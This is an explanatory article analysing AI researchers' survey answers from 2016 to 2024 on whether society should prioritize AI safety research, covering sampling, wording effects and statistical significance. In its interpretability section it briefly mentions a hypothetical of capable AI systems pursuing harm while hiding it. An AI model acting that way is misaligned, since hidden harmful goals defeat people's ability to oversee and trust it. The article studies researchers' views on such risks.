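# AI researchers' support for prioritizing AI safety research since 2016

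## The surveys and the question they repeat

In 2016, about half of the AI researchers who answered a survey said society should give more priority to AI safety research, meaning roughly work to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable. The figure was 69% by 2022 and has risen only slightly since, to about 70% in 2023 and, according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, 72% among responses from December 2024.

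All of these figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a questionnaire for people who have recently published at the leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run it four times with various collaborators, always led by Katja Grace. Each round is called a "wave" and is named for the year in which people answered, which is not always the year the results came out. The gap is longest for the 2024 wave, whose results came out in September 2026, about 21 months later. AI Impacts' report on that wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, therefore describes what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

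### A forecasting survey with a safety question in it

ESPAI began as an attempt to find out when AI would reach various abilities. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) justified the first wave in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by arguing that public policy has to anticipate advances in AI to adapt to them, and that expert judgement adds information to trends in computing hardware and in machines' performance on set tasks. The team came from AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the political science department at Yale. Many of their questions asked for dates or probabilities, such as when a machine would be able to fold laundry or drive a truck, or when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the team called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The priority of safety research came up in the seventh of eight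 groups of questions, just before the demographic items.

The safety figures are thus a by-product of a forecasting survey. This has made them easier to compare over time, because AI Impacts reran nearly the whole questionnaire in the same words, including the safety question, to see how the forecasts had changed.

Some standard complaints about ESPAI don't apply to this item. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 wave, that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting. But the safety question is about what society should do, not what will happen. A respondent who is bad at predicting when HLMI will arrive may still have a fair idea of whether the field neglects a line of research.

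### Who counts as an AI researcher

ESPAI defines an AI researcher as someone who published at a top venue in the year before the survey. In AI, peer-reviewed conferences serve much of the role that journals serve in other sciences. The 2016 and 2022 waves drew participants from two conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS in 2016) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In 2023, AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR), partly to reach a wider range of specialties.

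Most of the respondents are not safety specialists. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace gives a rough upper limit on the share who worked on reducing existential risk from AI in 2023. Asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents chose an answer as strong as "a great deal", which the questionnaire described as a particular interest. People whose job is to reduce existential risk from AI would very probably choose that answer, so they can hardly make up much more than a tenth of the sample. The limit doesn't cover people who work on biased algorithms or formal verification, who might well regard their work as safety research without ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines. Even so, the figures mostly reflect the views of AI researchers outside safety, and few respondents can have been judging the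 priority of their own work.

### How the team ran each wave

For the first wave, the team wrote to 1,634 authors. It kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and left the survey's content and goals out of the invitation, so that people with strong views would have no special reason to reply. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) used a slightly different procedure. The team randomly divided all the 2021 authors at the same two conferences between its own survey and one run by others, then contacted those in its half whose addresses it could find, about 4,271 people.

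The 2023 wave was far larger. The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a trial the team ran before writing to everyone, in which 1,003 randomly chosen people were offered payment and another 1,003 were not. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then offered $50 to all participants, including those in the unpaid group. The team generally uses payments of varying size, advance notices and repeated reminders, though Grace writes that it has experimented with the details over the years.

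*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, peer-reviewed version, October 2025) dates the 2023 survey from 5 October, when the first advance notices went out. Nobody could answer until the first invitations went out on 11 October.

AI Impacts kept the six venues for its 2024 survey. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 were left for the analysis after the team removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

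In 2019, Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the first ESPAI, and other colleagues ran a fifth survey, separate from ESPAI, of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports their answers on trust, governance and safety. The survey is valuable because it falls in the middle of the long gap between the first two ESPAI waves. However, AI Impacts points out that Zhang's team changed many of the 2016 questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of the data is not directly comparable.

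| | ESPAI 2016 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | ESPAI 2022 | ESPAI 2023 | ESPAI 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fielding dates | 3 May–28 June 2016 | September–October 2019 | 12 June–3 August 2022 | 11–24 October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Venues | NIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML (a random half of authors) | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | the same six as in 2023 |
| Invitations | 1,634 | – | about 4,271 | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 19,874 |
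| Respondents | 352 | 524 | 738, some partial | 2,778 | 2,052 (1,580 in the analysis) |
| Response rate | 21% | – | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Payment | a financial reward | – | – | $50 | – |
| Publication | 2017; journal version 2018 | 2021; forecasts in 2022 | 3 August 2022 | January 2024; journal version October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Source | Grace and colleagues | *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | AI Impacts | Grace and colleagues | Portfolio |

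The response rates were not all calculated the same way. The 15% for 2023 counts only working addresses and includes anyone who answered at least one question; over all 20,066 addresses, the rate would be just under 14%. The 10% for 2024 is 2,052 responses divided by all 19,874 addresses, so it includes people the team later dropped. A difference of a point or two between waves therefore means little, but the fall from 21% to 10% over eight years is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

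### The question

Respondents read a definition of AI safety research and a few examples, and are then asked, "How much should society prioritize AI safety research relative to how much it is ..." They can answer "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" or "much more". The support share, the key figure for this subject, is the percentage of respondents to the question who chose "more" or "much more".

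This question is relative to the present level of priority, which respondents must judge for themselves, so their answers depend on both how much priority they want and how much they think there is already. A researcher who wants one AI paper in ten to be about safety would answer "more" if she believes the present share is one in fifty, but "less" if she believes it is one in eight. If the amount of safety research grows while the priority people want stays the same, answers should shift towards "about the same" and "less". If the share answering "more" rises during a period of growth, that would suggest either that the priority respondents want increased faster than the research did or that they had not noticed the growth.

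The scale also gives little information about how much more priority respondents want. A researcher who would add a tenth to current efforts and one who would double them could both answer "more". The question doesn't mention anything society would have to give up, which probably makes "more" an easier answer than if respondents had to take the money from their own field.

### Why fewer people answered it than took the survey

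ESPAI covers too many topics to ask every respondent about all of them, so the team sends most questions to a random subset, usually between 5% and 50% of respondents according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 1,329 of the 2,778 people surveyed (48%) answered the safety question.

Half the sample gave no answer to the safety question because those respondents, chosen at random, never saw it. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a regular question answered it, and 90% answered even the most frequently skipped one. A random subset should resemble all the respondents except for sampling noise.

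The noise does grow as the subset shrinks. With 1,329 answers and a share near 70%, the conventional 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, against 1.7 points if all 2,778 had answered. The first wave, with 352 respondents in total, is much shakier. Grace and colleagues list the number of answers for a set of 2016 questions on whether AI progress might become explosive, and these run from 213 to 232. If the safety question drew about as many, a share near one half carries a margin of between 6 and 7 points. The rise of about 20 points between 2016 and 2022 is well outside anything of that size, whereas the one- or two-point steps since then could easily be noise. (These margins allow for chance only. They have nothing to say about whether the people who replied think like the people who did not.)

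### The same question, different people

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, which means that a new sample answers the question in each wave. It can show that the average answer changed, but it cannot by itself show that any individual's did. That requires a panel, which surveys the same people each time and can therefore show who changed their answer and in which direction.

Overall support can rise between surveys even if nobody changes their mind, because the mix of respondents can change. Suppose the field consists of two groups, and 40% of the first and 80% of the second want more safety research. If the first group makes up three quarters of the sample, the overall figure is 50%. If it later makes up one quarter, the figure is 70%. This is called a composition effect, and in this hypothetical example it is about as large as the real rise.

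The surveyed population changed a great deal between 2016 and 2022. In 2016 the team could reach 1,634 authors from the two conferences. In 2022 it reached about 4,271 after setting half of the authors aside, which implies a total of more than 8,000, roughly five times as many. Most people eligible in 2022 therefore cannot have been eligible in 2016. To address this, AI Impacts planned a "matched panel" alongside the 2022 wave. People who had taken part in 2016 or in Zhang's survey got the same questions as before, instead of a new random selection, so that their answers could be compared.

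The rise has three broad explanations, which can all be true at once. One is that researchers changed their minds. Re-interviewing the same researchers tests this directly, and related questions in the same survey give indirect evidence.

Another possible explanation for the rise is that the sample changed. Different sorts of researchers may now publish at these venues and so be invited to take the survey. The rise may also reflect nonresponse bias, which occurs when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. Response rates between 10% and 21% leave plenty of room for this bias, but it would have to grow to produce a rise, because a constant bias would raise every wave's result equally. The move from two venues to six is unlikely to explain the main increase, since it came in 2023, when support already stood at 69%.

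The last possible explanation is wording. A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is phrased, introduced or ordered, and AI researchers' answers show such effects. In 2023 the team asked some respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, and asked others how likely it was to exist by certain fixed dates. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. But wording can explain a change over time only if the text differs between waves or the same text brings different things to mind. A phrase like "AI safety research" could well have brought different things to mind in 2022 than in 2016, even if the question's wording stayed the same.

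## The share wanting more safety research, 2016 to 2024

Between 2016 and 2022, nearly all of the growth in the support share went to the strongest answer on the scale, "much more".

| | Much less | Less | About the same | More | Much more | Support share | Answers to this question (whole survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016, first tally | 5% | 6% | 41% | 35% | 12% | 48% | – (352) |
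| ESPAI 2016, later tally | 5% | 8% | 38% | 35% | 14% | 49% | – (352) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | – | – | – | – | – | 68% | – (524) |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2% | 9% | 20% | 35% | 33% | 69% | – (738) |
| ESPAI 2023 | – | – | – | – | – | 70% | 1,329 (2,778) |
| ESPAI 2024 | – | – | – | – | – | 72% | – (1,580) |

The first row comes from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts published the second row in August 2022, alongside that year's new results. For 2023, Grace and colleagues gave the combined 70% in their text and the five-way split in a chart. They pooled two versions of the question, one with an extra example of safety research, because the answers did not differ detectably (p = 0.564).

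The 72% figure for 2024 comes from a press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which doesn't give the share choosing each of the five answers or the number of people who answered this question. Its wording matches the top two answer options, so the figure probably measures support the same way as in the other waves.

Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. In 2022, for example, 35% and 33% add up to 68%, but AI Impacts reports 69%. These figures are consistent if the unrounded total is between 68.5% and 69%.

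### Which figure is right for 2016

In the paper on the first wave, 48% of respondents wanted safety research prioritized more and 12% wanted it prioritized less. AI Impacts has since put the share wanting more at 49%, both on its 2022 results page and in the post announcing those results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022).

Rounding can't explain this difference. The share answering "about the same" is 41% in the first tally and 38% in the second, while "less" goes from 6% to 8% and "much more" from 12% to 14%. The two tallies must be based on slightly different sets of responses.

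AI Impacts' results page for 2022 gives no reason for the change. The original paper shows signs that the team was already working with more than one version of the data. Grace and colleagues give 352 respondents in the main text but 406 in a comparison with people who did not respond. They also write that 67% of researchers thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, but their supplementary table has 65%. A different rule for including partial responses, or later cleaning of the data, could produce such discrepancies. Grace and colleagues also attribute a one-year shift in the 2022 forecast for HLMI to "small code changes and improvements to data cleaning". The 2016 safety answers may have changed for the same reason, but that is a guess.

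The choice of tally for 2016 makes little difference. If about 220 people answered the question that year, judging by the counts for other questions in that wave, one percentage point is about two people, and the largest gap between the tallies is six or seven people. The later figure of 49% is the better baseline because AI Impacts published it together with the 2022 result and probably processed the two in the same way. The rise to 2022 is 20 points from that baseline and 21 points from the earlier figure.

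In both tallies of the 2016 answers, at least 47% of respondents wanted more safety research, with 35% answering "more" and at least 12% answering "much more". One advocacy page implies a starting share of 39%, which is too low and would overstate the rise to 2022 by half.

In 2016, 48% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, which is less than half. Grace and colleagues nevertheless list this result under the heading that society should prioritize research on minimizing AI's risks. The heading makes more sense as a comparison, since four times as many respondents wanted more priority as wanted less. By 2022 the ratio was about six to one.

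AI Impacts reports that the median respondent in 2022 chose "more". In 2016 the median answer was "about the same", but only 51% of respondents chose that or a lower answer, so a shift of two percentage points would have moved the median up a category. The median is therefore a poor guide to how far opinion shifted.

### The growth of "much more"

The share choosing "more" was 35% in both 2016 and 2022, while "much more" rose from 14% to 33% and "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. Among people who wanted a higher priority for safety research, the share choosing "much more" rose from 29% to 48%, a change that the support share does not measure.

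The totals would look the same whether about a fifth of the sample moved from "about the same" straight to "much more", or about a fifth moved from "about the same" to "more" while another fifth moved from "more" to "much more". A change in the mix of researchers surveyed could also produce these totals.

The share of respondents wanting less or much less priority for safety research hardly changed, going from 13% in 2016 (12% in the original paper) to 11% in 2022. This is a little surprising, because if every researcher had become more favourable by the same amount, this share should have fallen more. For a rough estimate, suppose that attitudes follow a bell curve and that the five answers are slices of it. Moving the whole curve far enough to produce the growth in "more" and "much more" would have cut the share from 13% to about 5%.

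So the change looks less like a general warming than like a loss of people content with the present level, beside a small group of sceptics who stayed about as common as before. (The sceptics of 2022 need not be the sceptics of 2016, of course.)

Less evidence is available after 2022. In January 2024 AI Impacts announced its new results in a series of posts, reproduced by the news site DailyAI, and noted that the share answering "much more" was well above its 2016 level. That was already true in 2022, so the comparison doesn't show whether the share kept growing. The nearly flat support share doesn't show this either, because it combines "more" and "much more" and would not change if respondents moved from one to the other.

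The 2023 sample is large enough to detect a shift of that size. Assuming about 350 answers in 2022, a change of about six points or more in the share answering "much more" would be distinguishable from chance, but a smaller one might not be.

### How much of the change could be chance

The usual measure of sampling noise is the standard error. For a share $p$ based on $n$ answers it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

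About 95% of random samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. The standard error of the difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. By convention, a difference more than 1.96 times its standard error is called statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

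The calculation depends on how many people answered this question. Only the 2023 wave in the table has a firm count, so the others have to be assumed. For 2022, 350 is reasonable because, according to Grace and colleagues, between 339 and 386 people answered that year's questions about explosive AI progress. Responses to the equivalent questions in 2016 suggest about 220 for that year. For 2019 and 2024, half of each full sample (262 and 790 people) is a cautious choice and close to the 48% who answered the safety question in 2023.

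With these numbers, the standard error for 2016 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{220}} = 0.034$$

or 3.4 percentage points. For 2022 it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69 \times 0.31}{350}} = 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference is then 4.2 points. The rise of 20 points is 4.8 times as large, and chance would produce a gap like that only about twice in a million tries. The 95% range for the true rise runs from about 12 to 28 points.

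| Comparison | Change in support share | Answers used | Standard error of the change | Change divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | +19 points | 220 and 262 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 2016 to 2022 | +20 points | 220 and 350 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 2019 to 2022 | +1 point | 262 and 350 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| 2022 to 2023 | +1 point | 350 and 1,329 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 2023 to 2024 | +2 points | 1,329 and 790 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
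| 2022 to 2024 | +3 points | 350 and 790 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The rise from 2016 to 2022 would still be statistically significant if only 45 people had answered the question in each wave, so the result does not depend on guessing the number of respondents correctly. Using the original 48% for 2016 makes the gap slightly larger. The growth in the share answering "much more" is clearer still, at 5.5 times its standard error.

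None of the later increases is close to statistically significant. Even if all 738 respondents in 2022 and all 1,580 in 2024 had answered the question, the three-point rise between those waves would be only about 1.5 times its standard error. The changes are all upward, which is consistent with a slow increase, but chance also fairly often produces three small changes in the same direction (counting the one from 2019 to 2022).

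Support may still be growing. With the counts in the table, the 95% range for the change from 2022 to 2024 runs from a fall of about three points to a rise of about nine. A nine-point rise would be a substantial change in the field's opinion, though the range excludes another jump of 20 points.

The 95% range for the 2016 level is about 42% to 56%, so it is uncertain whether most researchers wanted more safety research that year. The ranges for later years all lie above 60%, and by 2022 most of those willing to answer the survey clearly wanted more.

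### Most of the rise came before ChatGPT

Most of the growth in support came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the release can't explain it, even though it made the abilities of language models plain to almost everybody. AI Impacts stopped accepting responses to its 2022 survey on 3 August, nearly four months before the release, and 69% of respondents already wanted more safety research. That share was 20 points higher than in 2016, and the total gain by the end of 2024 was 23 points.

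Researchers' support for prioritizing safety research rose by only one point in the next wave, and Grace and colleagues concluded that developments since 2022 had not substantially changed it. They describe the year before the survey as eventful, with the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, two widely signed public letters on AI safety, and the first moves towards regulation in the United States, Britain and the European Union. Researchers also came to expect HLMI much sooner over that year.

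The support share still had room to rise after 2022. That year, 31% of respondents chose neither "more" nor "much more", including 20% who chose "about the same" and were probably the easiest to persuade. The share could have risen noticeably if the events of 2023 had persuaded many of them. It would not have captured extra concern among researchers who had already chosen "more", since they could only switch to "much more".

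The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the rise came even earlier. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they report that 68% of respondents thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it had at the time. Taken at face value, this means that 19 of the 20 points gained by 2022 came in roughly the first three years, at nearly six points a year. The share then rose by only four points in the five years from late 2019 to the end of 2024.

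This would be an early plateau. GPT-3, the language model that first drew wide attention to the approach behind ChatGPT, came out in 2020, so the large language models that now dominate discussion of AI's risks cannot have caused the rise in support between 2016 and 2019.

The comparison is the weak point, because Zhang's team changed many of the 2016 questions. If support had grown at a constant rate from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, it would have been about 60% when Zhang's team did its survey in the autumn of 2019. For the early plateau to be an illusion, differences in wording must have added about eight points to the 2019 result. That is a large effect, but a different introduction or definition could conceivably produce it.

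Without the 2019 survey, it is hard to show that growth slowed at all. The share rose by an average of a little over three points a year between 2016 and 2022. If that pace had continued, it would have gained about eight more points by December 2024 and reached 77%. The reported figure was 72%, but sampling error is just large enough that the true gain could have been eight points. ESPAI's results show that support rose a great deal before August 2022, but they only weakly favour a slowdown afterwards. The case for a plateau beginning as early as 2019 depends on treating Zhang's question as equivalent to ESPAI's.

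## What the question counted as AI safety research

ESPAI gives respondents a broad definition of AI safety research, which covers any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at making the systems more capable.

Under this definition, research using any method counts as AI safety research if it concerns AI and mainly aims to reduce its risks. It could be a mathematical proof, a lab experiment or a study of liability law. The definition also sets no minimum size for the risk, so it covers work to stop a chatbot from giving bad tax advice as well as work to stop a machine from wiping out humanity.

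A clause in brackets excludes safety gains that come only from better capabilities. A more accurate image classifier in a hospital will miss fewer tumours, but work meant to raise its accuracy still counts as capabilities research. Without this clause, many AI researchers could have counted their ordinary work as safety research. Some work is still hard to classify. For example, training a language model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, and researchers could reasonably disagree about which aim was primary.

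### The examples in each wave

After the definition comes a short list of things that AI safety research "might include".

| Example | 2016 | 2022 | 2023, half of those asked | 2023, the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making machine learning easier for humans to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Long-term existential risks from AI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
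| Formal verification specific to AI | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Finding, measuring and reducing bias in AI models | no | no | no | yes |
| Policy research on maximizing AI's public benefits | yes | yes | yes | yes |

AI Impacts published the full wording for 2022. The evidence for 2016 comes from the team's later statements. Grace and colleagues say that respondents before 2023 received four examples, and in their January 2024 preprint they describe the four-example version as matching the previous surveys. AI Impacts mentions a few changes to the questionnaire between 2016 and 2022. Those described in the preprint are minor edits to the tasks in the forecasting questions and don't affect the safety question.

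The example about bias and fairness first appeared in 2023, and only half of the people who got the question saw it. Readers could easily think everyone saw it, because AI Impacts prints only the five-example version on its 2023 results page, directly above the answers of all 1,329 respondents. Neither the new example nor any change made in the 2024 questionnaire can explain a rise that had already happened by August 2022.

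The team assigned the two versions at random, so comparing them tests how much the examples matter. If the five answers are scored from 1 for "much less" to 5 for "much more", one standard deviation is almost exactly one step. The two groups' averages differed by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.03 steps. With about 665 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.11 steps, so the true effect could be as large as 0.14 steps. That is about a third of the rise in the average answer between 2016 and 2022, which was about 0.44 steps.

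It's not obvious why the new example made so little difference. Most respondents may already have counted work on bias as safety research, or they may have skimmed the list and answered from their own idea of AI safety. It is also possible that the example won some people over and put others off. (Someone who mainly fears extinction might be less keen on a category that includes fairness audits.)

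The experiment is weaker evidence that wording didn't distort the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, because a different definition of safety could easily matter more than one extra example. For their early plateau to be an illusion, wording must have added eight points, or roughly 0.18 steps on the five-point scale. That is slightly more than the bias example could plausibly have added. A small change to the examples would therefore probably not have created a false plateau, but a narrower or more appealing definition might have.

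### Different reasons to answer "more"

The examples are different enough that people with little in common could all support the category.

Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its output. The questionnaire counts it as AI safety research only when its purpose is safety and robustness, but people can want it for very different reasons. Grace and colleagues write that uninterpretable reasoning could lead to anything from unjust treatment of people to capable systems that pursue harm while hiding it. Someone who audits automated loan decisions and someone who fears deceptive machines could both want more of this work. In the 2023 survey, 61% of the 912 respondents who answered a question about interpretability thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices.

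An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of something comparably permanent, such as humanity losing control of its future. This example is the closest to what people often mean by AI safety in public debate. A researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely might still want a few more people to study the risk, while one who regards the whole subject as a distraction might choose "less" because of this example alone.

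Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification, for instance that a controller will never send a command outside a safe range. It appeals to people who build aircraft, medical devices or cars. Supporting it requires no view on smarter-than-human machines, so a researcher could want much more verification and still dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

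The policy example fits the definition poorly. The definition covers only research that aims mainly to minimize risks, but the example is research on how to "maximize the public benefits of AI", with no mention of risk. An economist who wants poor countries to have access to AI tutors could support that research without worrying about AI. It's hard to say how many respondents noticed the mismatch, but the example extends the category beyond any usual sense of safety.

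Respondents couldn't rate different kinds of safety research separately. Someone who would triple the funding for verification and abolish existential risk research had to combine the two views into one answer, and readers of the results can't tell how she did it. The question's examples also cover only a small part of the field. A 2025 survey of specialists listed 105 technical areas of AI safety and security research, and that list leaves out policy work. The 70% who wanted more safety research in 2023 could therefore have disagreed about nearly everything within that very large category.

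### What respondents worried about

In 2023 the team added questions asking 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The answers give some idea of which risks they took seriously.

| Scenario | Share who saw "substantial" or "extreme" concern, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, e.g. deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
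| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, e.g. engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

These five scenarios, which had the highest shares, mostly involve people using AI to do harm or AI making an existing social problem worse. None requires an AI to have its own goals.

In the 2024 wave, 83% of respondents rated AI spreading false information a substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. For 2023, Grace and colleagues reported the goals result only in a chart, where it ranks seventh of eleven scenarios. Its share must have been between 30% and 71%, since every scenario exceeded 30% and the five in the table had the highest figures. False information therefore ranked well above badly set goals in both waves.

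Many respondents therefore probably had misuse or social harm in mind when they asked for more safety research. Research on detecting deepfakes fits the definition, for example, although neither list of examples mentions false information. The inference is loose, because people can be concerned about a problem without believing that research can solve it. They might think better law enforcement is the remedy for deepfakes. Grace and colleagues also point out that a scenario may seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and the ratings don't distinguish these reasons.

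Support for work on alignment, meaning the attempt to make an AI system's goals match what people want, was much weaker. The team summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. It then asked how valuable it is to work on this problem today compared with other problems in AI. In 2023 only 31% answered "more valuable" or "much more valuable", 39% said "as valuable" and 30% said less, even though 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. The year before, 27% had considered the work more valuable and 40% less. So the large majority who favored more priority for safety research did not translate into a majority for putting alignment ahead of other AI problems. The two results are compatible because the Russell question was about the value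 of alignment work relative to other work, while the safety question was about whether safety research should have more priority than it does now. A researcher who considers alignment exactly as valuable as computer vision could still think that it gets far too little attention.

### What came before the question

The order of ESPAI's questions may have had a large effect on answers elsewhere in the survey. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better than humans by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers. Grace and colleagues list this order as one possible cause of the gap, but they do not claim to know the explanation.

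Respondents in 2016 saw a good deal of material about powerful AI before they reached the safety question. Grace and colleagues give the rough order of the questions in their paper on that wave. The first questions were about when HLMI would arrive, followed by the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very quickly. Then came a question about HLMI's long-run effects, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome, and later one about why people disagree about AI timelines and one about "AI Safety". Each respondent saw only some of this, but it probably drew attention to advanced AI and its dangers. That could raise support in every wave, though a constant effect can't produce a rise from one wave to the next.

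The group containing the safety question also included Russell's argument. An account of machines that behave like the genie in the lamp would be an obvious way to make people want more safety research, if it came immediately before. Most respondents probably never saw both. In 2023, 1,322 people answered whether Russell had identified an important problem and 1,329 answered the safety question, which adds up to 2,651, almost exactly the 2,650 who finished the survey. The simplest explanation is that the team gave each person one or the other. The earlier counts are consistent with this, since the safety question had 263 answers in 2022, when 536 people finished, and 167 in 2016, when 352 responded. (These counts are smaller than the 220 and 350 used to estimate the role of chance. With the correct numbers, the 20-point rise is about 4.2 times its standard error instead of 4.8, still far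 more than chance would normally produce.)

In 2022 the team added two questions about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and asked some respondents one of them. If that question came before the one about prioritizing safety research, it could have made respondents more worried and so contributed to the rise in support.

The 2023 survey helps test whether the new extinction questions caused the 20-point rise in support in 2022. In 2022, 311 people answered an extinction question, equal to 58% of the number who finished the survey. In 2023, 2,637 people did, which was nearly everyone. If the questions caused the whole rise while reaching only 58% of respondents, they must have raised support by about 34 points among those who saw them. Showing them to everyone in 2023 should then have added another 14 points, but support rose by one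 point. Something else could have reduced support at the same time, but it would have had to cancel the effect almost exactly. The extinction questions may have contributed a few points to the 2022 figure, but they are very unlikely to account for most of the rise.

In 2023, AI Impacts also rearranged some questions and added the eleven scenarios and a third extinction question that specified the next 100 years. Any of these changes might have influenced the later answers. But earlier in the 2023 survey, the team also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Respondents who had just given that answer might well have been less inclined to call for more safety research.

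### More than the present level

The relative wording can matter a lot. A hypothetical researcher might want 5% of all effort in AI to go to safety, and say "much more" if that is at least three times the present share.

| Share she believes safety gets now | What she wants, as a multiple of that | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | much more |
| 3% | 1.7 | more |
| 5% | 1 | about the same |
| 8% | 0.6 | less |

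Her wish is identical in every row. If $w$ is the share a respondent wants and $b$ is the share she believes safety has already, her answer depends on the ratio

$$r = \frac{w}{b}$$

and on how large a ratio she would describe as "much more". AI Impacts' results for 2022 and 2023 contain no estimates of $b$ from respondents, so the answers cannot reveal $w$.

This affects how to read the nearly flat results since 2022. If safety's share of AI research has been growing and respondents know it, then $b$ has increased, and $r$ stays the same only if $w$ has increased by the same factor. For $r$ to stay the same, a researcher who wanted 5% when she believed the share was 1% would have to want 10% once she believed it was 2%. A steady support share would then mean that demand for safety research was rising as fast as supply.

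If the priority respondents wanted for safety research had stayed fixed, their answers should have shifted downwards, but they changed little between 2022 and 2023. The share answering "much more" went from 33% to 34%, "more" from 35% to 36%, and "about the same" from 20% to 22%.

But respondents may not have noticed any growth, since a person can publish at a large conference every year without knowing roughly how many of its papers are about safety. The question also leaves open whether priority means safety's share of the total or its absolute amount, and respondents may interpret it differently. If spending on safety and spending on AI as a whole both triple, a respondent thinking of shares would see no change in priority, while one thinking of amounts would see a large increase.

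The same arithmetic could raise support without anybody wanting a larger share for safety than before. Our researcher might have believed in 2016 that safety already had 5% of the effort, and answered "about the same". By 2022 the rest of the field has grown much faster than safety research, and she puts safety's share at 1.5%. She still wants 5%, which is now 3.3 times the current share, so she answers "much more". Her estimate of safety's share has changed, but not her view of how important safety is. This resembles the pattern from 2016 to 2022, when "about the same" lost about as many points as "much more" gained. The resemblance is only suggestive, since growing alarm about AI could produce the same totals.

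### Who should prioritize it, and at what cost

"Society" could refer to governments, companies, universities, charities or everybody at once. One respondent may want public agencies to fund more safety research but not want her own employer to transfer staff to it. Another, who distrusts government, may want the reverse. Both can choose "more", so the share of respondents in support doesn't measure support for any particular programme or law.

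"Prioritize" is just as open to interpretation. It might mean giving safety research more money, researchers, computing power, places at conferences or attention. The question also doesn't specify what safety research should have priority over. Some respondents probably compared it with research on capabilities, while others may have compared it with everything a society spends money on, where even a tiny increase for AI safety could take money from hospitals or malaria nets.

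The question also doesn't mention what researchers would have to give up to prioritize safety research, which probably raises support. A question from the 2023 wave about the pace of AI comes a little closer to posing a trade-off. Of the 675 respondents asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The comparison is imperfect because researchers can want more safety research without wanting slower progress, but it suggests that they agree much less once a question involves something many of them value.

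The question didn't mention what would be given up to prioritize safety research, and this affects the level of support more than the trend. The 2016 question didn't mention it either, so the omission can't by itself explain the rise.

### The same words in 2016 and 2022

Even if the question's wording did not change, "AI safety research" may have made many researchers think of speculation about superintelligence in 2016 and, by 2022, of practical work on failures in systems already in use. A respondent whose priorities had not changed might then have become more willing to support it. The definition limits this effect by specifying what counts, but only for respondents who read it carefully. The bias example made no visible difference, so it is possible that many did not.

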